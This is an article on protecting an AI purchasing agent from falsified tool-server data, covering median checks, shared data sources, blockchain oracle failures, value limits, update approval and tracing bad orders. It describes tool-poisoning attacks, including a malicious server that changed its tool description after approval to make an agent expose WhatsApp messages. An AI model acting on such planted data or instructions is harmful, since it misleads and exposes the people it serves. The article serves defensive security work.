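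An average loss is a poor guide when the harm is severe or permanent. If `get_spec` gives a valve's maximum pressure as 25 bar when the true limit is 16, someone could get hurt, so the company should confirm that value before every order, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also grades approval by stakes. It recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. But approval by several agents gives little protection against false data. If all of them read the same quotation of 58.50, they will all agree that supplier B is cheaper.

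A human approver can make the same mistake. Under Microsoft's gateway draft, the approval request contains the agent's identity, the tool's name and the call's arguments. A buyer would therefore see an order to supplier B for 200 valves at 52.00 euros, with every detail correct. To notice the problem, the buyer also needs the rejected quotation from supplier A, the last confirmed price and the reason for the alarm.

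### Asking a second source

After blocking the false price, the agent still needs supplier A's real price. Suppose three sources can provide it: supplier A's tool server, a distributor's server, and a price list that supplier A publishes separately.

```text
supplier A's tool server   58.50   (false)
distributor's server       48.90
published price list       48.50

mean   = (58.50 + 48.90 + 48.50) / 3 = 51.97
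median = middle value                = 48.90
```

The median and the mean both lead the agent to supplier A, but the mean does so only narrowly. If the attacker quoted 58.70 instead, the mean would rise above the competitor's 52.00 and the agent would switch. The median would stay at 48.90 even if the attacker quoted a million euros, and it would fall only to 48.50 if the attacker quoted one cent. With three sources, one false value cannot push the median outside the range of the two honest ones. With five sources, two false values cannot push it outside the range of the three honest ones.

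Under a stricter agreement rule, the agent might accept a price only if at least two sources are within 2% of each other, and otherwise ask a person. Here 48.50 and 48.90 agree, so the third source's different price is evidence against supplier A's server. For yes-or-no fields such as `in_stock`, the agent can use a majority vote instead. With only two sources, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong.

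The sources being compared have to report the same price. A price per pack of ten, a price with tax or last month's price will differ from the others even if nobody has tampered with it. Supplier B's price can't be used to check supplier A's, because the two companies may charge different amounts. Many facts also have only one authoritative source. If supplier A gives the company a private discount, no distributor can confirm it, and the company has to check its contract or call supplier A's sales office.

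### When the sources share one upstream

The median works only if the sources fail independently. Suppose the distributor's server simply forwards supplier A's database, and an attacker has edited that database:

```text
supplier A's tool server   58.50   (false)
distributor's server       58.50   (false, copied from the same database)
published price list       48.50

median = 58.50
```

If two of three sources return the same false value, the median is false and the agreement rule rejects the one correct source as an outlier. If the sources are independent and each has a 1% chance of being false, two or more will be false only about 0.03% of the time. If all three copy one database, that risk rises to 1%.

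It can be hard to tell from outside whether providers share a source, so the company should ask each one where its data comes from. It should also look for prices that always change at the same moment, identical `as_of` times and identical mistakes.

Blockchain applications have had this problem for years. A program on a blockchain cannot look up an outside price itself, so it depends on a price feed, called an oracle. Chainlink, a large provider, takes the median of reports from many operators. Lending services use such feeds to decide whether a borrower's collateral still covers the loan, and a wrong price can cost millions within minutes.

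Compound, a lending service, took its price for the token DAI from a single exchange, Coinbase. DAI is meant to be worth one dollar, but on 26 November 2020 it briefly rose to about $1.30 there. Borrowers who owed DAI seemed to owe about 30% more, and other users' programs forced the sale of roughly $89 million of collateral.

More sources did not help Mango Markets, another lending and trading service. According to US regulators, a trader in October 2022 bought large amounts of its MNGO token on the three exchanges that supplied the price feed. The price rose more than tenfold, and the trader used the inflated holdings to withdraw over $110 million. All three exchanges reported real trades, but one person's purchases had moved all their prices, so a median would have been just as inflated.

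### Checks on the value itself

Some false values contradict the request, the rest of the response or the limits of what is possible. Ordinary code can find these contradictions without a second source or a baseline:

```text
the reply's sku is the sku the agent requested
as_of is recent and not in the future
unit price × quantity = total
the increase since the last confirmed price is within the contract limit
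```

Comparing product codes fails if the server also rewrites the `sku` field. Checking the total helps when an attacker alters only one number. A quotation for 200 valves at 58.50 euros each should total 11,700 euros, so a total of 9,700 euros would reveal that the unit price was 48.50 euros before the change. An attacker who controls the whole response can change both the unit price and the total.

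Limits work best when they follow from a known constraint. If supplier A's contract allows a rise of at most 5% a quarter, a price of 48.50 can rise to 50.92. A quotation of 58.50 breaks the contract, so the company can refuse it even if it is genuine. For physical data, the limit may come from nature or engineering. A tank cannot gain more water in an hour than its inlet can deliver, and a lorry cannot be 900 kilometres away an hour after leaving the depot. These rules don't need a training period free of manipulated data, but like learned ranges they let smaller errors through.

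A limit can also cause harm when the true value crosses it. In May 2022, the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. Chainlink's feed had a built-in minimum of about ten US cents and stopped there, while the market price fell to around one cent. Users of the lending service Venus deposited LUNA at the feed's price and borrowed against it, which left Venus with a shortfall of about $11 million. When a value crosses a limit, the monitor should stop the decision and ask for confirmation, because replacing the value with the limit or the last accepted price creates a new false value.

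### Accepting a legitimate update

Most changes are honest, so the company needs a routine way to accept them. Suppose supplier A announces that it now quotes per pack of ten. A careful procedure would run as follows:

1. The monitor holds `get_price` and keeps the old snapshot in force.
2. A buyer who knows the product confirms the change with the supplier, using a phone number from the contract and not one from the server's response.
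3. A second person, usually from the security team, reads the difference between the old and new definitions.
4. The company records new definitions and responses in several sessions, at different times and through the agent's own account.
5. The buyer compares some of the recorded prices with invoices or the published list.
6. The company stores the new snapshot with the date, the reason and both approvers' names, and updates every limit that used the old unit.
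7. The monitor releases the tool, and the old snapshot stays in the archive.

A security reviewer can spot a suspicious new input but may not know what a valve costs, and the buyer may not recognise an instruction hidden in a description.

Recording over several sessions guards against servers that change soon after approval. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and, after its second use, switched to one that made the agent expose a user's WhatsApp messages. A snapshot from the first connection alone would have missed the change.

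Microsoft's gateway draft has an operation that replaces a stored baseline, but the operation does not require an approver's name or a reason. A company could record both in each snapshot's optional field for additional information. The company should also restrict who can run the operation, and never allow the agent to run it, because anyone who can replace the baseline can make false data look normal.

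### Tracing and reversing earlier decisions

The monitor may raise an alarm weeks after the server began to return a false value, so the investigation should go back to the last date on which the company independently confirmed the price. If that was 3 November and the alarm came on 24 November, the company needs every response from supplier A's server in those three weeks and every decision that used one.

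This is easy only if the records connect the two. Each order should list the identifiers of the quotations behind it:

```text
order 8841:   200 × VALVE-220 from supplier B at 52.00
based on:     r-9b04e1   (supplier A, 58.50)
              q-5520     (supplier B, 52.00)
```

Microsoft's draft requires an audit entry for each call, with the time, agent, tool, arguments and decision, and a separate record for each scan of a response. Neither record has to contain the returned data. A company that kept only these records would know that the agent had requested a price on 12 November, but not that the answer was 58.50. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for logs that show both which tools the system used and what information it retrieved.

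The company can then work out each decision again with the correct price. Suppose it finds three orders to supplier B at 52.00 euros, while supplier A's real price was 48.50 throughout:

| Order | Would the correct price have changed it? | Overpayment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 valves, delivered | Yes | 700 euros | Ask supplier B about a return |
| 50 valves, delivered | No, supplier A could not deliver in time | None | None |
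| 400 valves, not yet shipped | Yes | 1,400 euros | Cancel and reorder from supplier A |

It's better to apply the written purchasing rule by hand or in ordinary code than to rerun the agent, because the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to the price.

As well as using the false price in orders, the agent may have saved it in its memory, quoted it in a report or passed it to another agent. The price may also remain in the context of an open session, so the company should close that session and start a new one. If the monitor uses a rolling baseline, the false prices have shifted it, and the company has to restore a version from before 3 November.

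Some decisions have effects that can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudulent account or a burst valve. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The purchasing company could apply this by preferring suppliers that allow cancellation within a day and having the monitor recheck supplier A's server before that day ends.

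### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance gives more detailed advice about changed definitions and hidden instructions than about false values. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and verifying the list regularly. It also recommends validating tool responses, but the stated purpose is to stop malicious or unsafe instructions. False data comes under a different recommendation, to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. A company that followed it would check the claim that supplier B was cheapest, and could discover the false quotation.

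The NSA warns that a server can often change its capabilities after approval without a new request for consent. It advises against implicitly trusting any tool's output, even if the tool has passed a review. It lists filters for length, forbidden keywords, call rates and application-specific rules. A false price would pass the first three, so the company would have to write its own rule to catch it. The NSA also recommends logging every call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It further recommends adding signatures and expiry times to messages. An expiry time would help against an intruder who replays an old price, as long as the intruder can't sign new messages.

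OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, includes tool poisoning and tampering with dependencies in its *MCP Top 10*, a beta list of the main MCP risks. For tool poisoning, Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* advises developers to treat tool descriptions and outputs as untrusted, inspect an agent's behaviour at runtime and sign tool manifests. The signature covers only the tool's definition, not its outputs.

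OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) covers sandboxing, server discovery, approval workflows and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide as advising users to understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it while it runs. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which shares its initials with Microsoft's specification, defines where agent platforms should let policies intervene. Each company still has to write its own policy for when to treat a price as suspicious.

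The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group covers tamper-evident records of tool calls and changed behaviour, and is still discussing how to treat changes after approval. The group only examines proposals and passes them to the responsible working groups, so any requirement would have to come from one of those.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. Comparing valve prices for a buyer could be such a task, but spending 10,400 euros on the agent's own judgement probably isn't.
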